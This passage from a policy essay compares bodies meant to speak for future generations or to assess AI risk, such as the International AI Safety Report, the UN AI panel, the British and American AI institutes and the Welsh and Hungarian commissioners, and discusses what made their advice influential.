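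Ordinary citizens can also speak for future generations. In Japan, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment in which groups of three chose between taking 3,600 yen and taking 2,700 yen. Each time a group took the larger amount, both options fell by 900 yen for all later groups. Only 28% of groups chose the smaller amount, but 60% did when one member of each group was assigned to speak for later groups.

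This is a large effect for such a simple change, but the stakes were small and the players knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group. Voters rarely know how AI policy will affect later generations. Governments can also ignore what citizens recommend. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals on climate change, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". The government weakened or dropped many of them, and in early 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

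### Bodies that assess AI

AI now has bodies resembling the IPCC. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its independent authors, who published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. An advisory panel that includes nominees from about 30 countries comments on drafts. Governments do not approve the text line by line, so the authors can work much faster than the IPCC, but governments can also more easily dismiss conclusions they never formally accepted.

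The International AI Safety Report summarizes evidence and does not recommend policies. Its first edition described experts as split over loss of control. Some found it implausible, some expected it, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. That edition was written for a summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's declaration paid little attention to catastrophic risk, and the American and British governments did not sign it.

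The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write a yearly report for a new series of government meetings, the first planned for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel covers only non-military uses, must not prescribe policy, and has no right to examine companies' models. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. It is too early to judge the panel's influence.

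National AI institutes are narrower in scope but work more closely with the technology. Britain's institute, set up in November 2023, reported funding of about £66 million a year in 2025. The much smaller American institute is part of the government's standards agency. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, under voluntary agreements. Unlike the international reports, these tests can reveal a problem while a company still has time to fix it.

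The companies' own accounts show that government testing has changed how they protect their models. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said it had redesigned some of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them. Neither account describes a release that the institutes stopped. Companies also choose what to publicize, and they have more reason to report problems they fixed than advice they ignored.

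The British and American AI safety institutes both survived a change of government, although neither had its own law to protect it. The new governments did change their priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government can therefore keep a body's staff and models while changing which risks it examines.

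### Why some advice changed policy

The table compares five of these bodies on features that might explain their influence.

| Body | Must government answer it? | Who sets its budget? | Can it go to court? | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | No | Member governments | No | Since 1988 |
| Welsh commissioner | Yes, after a formal review | Welsh ministers | Not to enforce the Act | Since 2016 |
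| Hungarian commissioner | Yes | Parliament | Yes | Lost independence in 2012 |
| Finnish committee | Government submits a report each term | Parliament | No | Since 1993 |
| British AI institute | No | Ministers | No | Since 2023 |

A duty to reply seems to help when ignoring the advice has consequences. Hungarian officials knew that Fülöp might take them to court, and British ministers knew that the Climate Change Committee would publicly report on their progress. But Welsh public bodies can reply to a review and carry on as before. Howe wanted commissioners to be able to follow up on reviews and ask a court to enforce them. Giving them these powers would better test whether enforcement changes decisions.

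None of these bodies controls other people's spending, and they have had the least success with budgets. Fülöp could not change the Hungarian budget, the Welsh commissioner could not secure protected money for prevention, and a high score on the British register did not bring funding for pandemic preparations. AI institutes would face the same limit if they recommended a large safety program. They could do more about a flaw in a particular model, which a company can often fix cheaply.

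Such bodies also need protection from abolition, though survival is a poor measure of success, because a body can last by challenging nobody. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technology since the 1970s, and in 2011 the British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission. Neither had to find that the advice was wrong. Independent funding would have protected both bodies better than a good reputation did.

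These cases are also a selected sample, because they are the ones researchers and campaigners write about. Bodies that governments quietly ignored or closed probably receive less study. Countries that create such bodies may also already care more about the future, in which case their policies would look more far-sighted even if the bodies did nothing. A fairer test would compare spending on prevention by Welsh councils and similar English councils before and after 2015. That would require better data, since Wales's auditor general was still asking the government in 2025 to work out how much public bodies spend on prevention.
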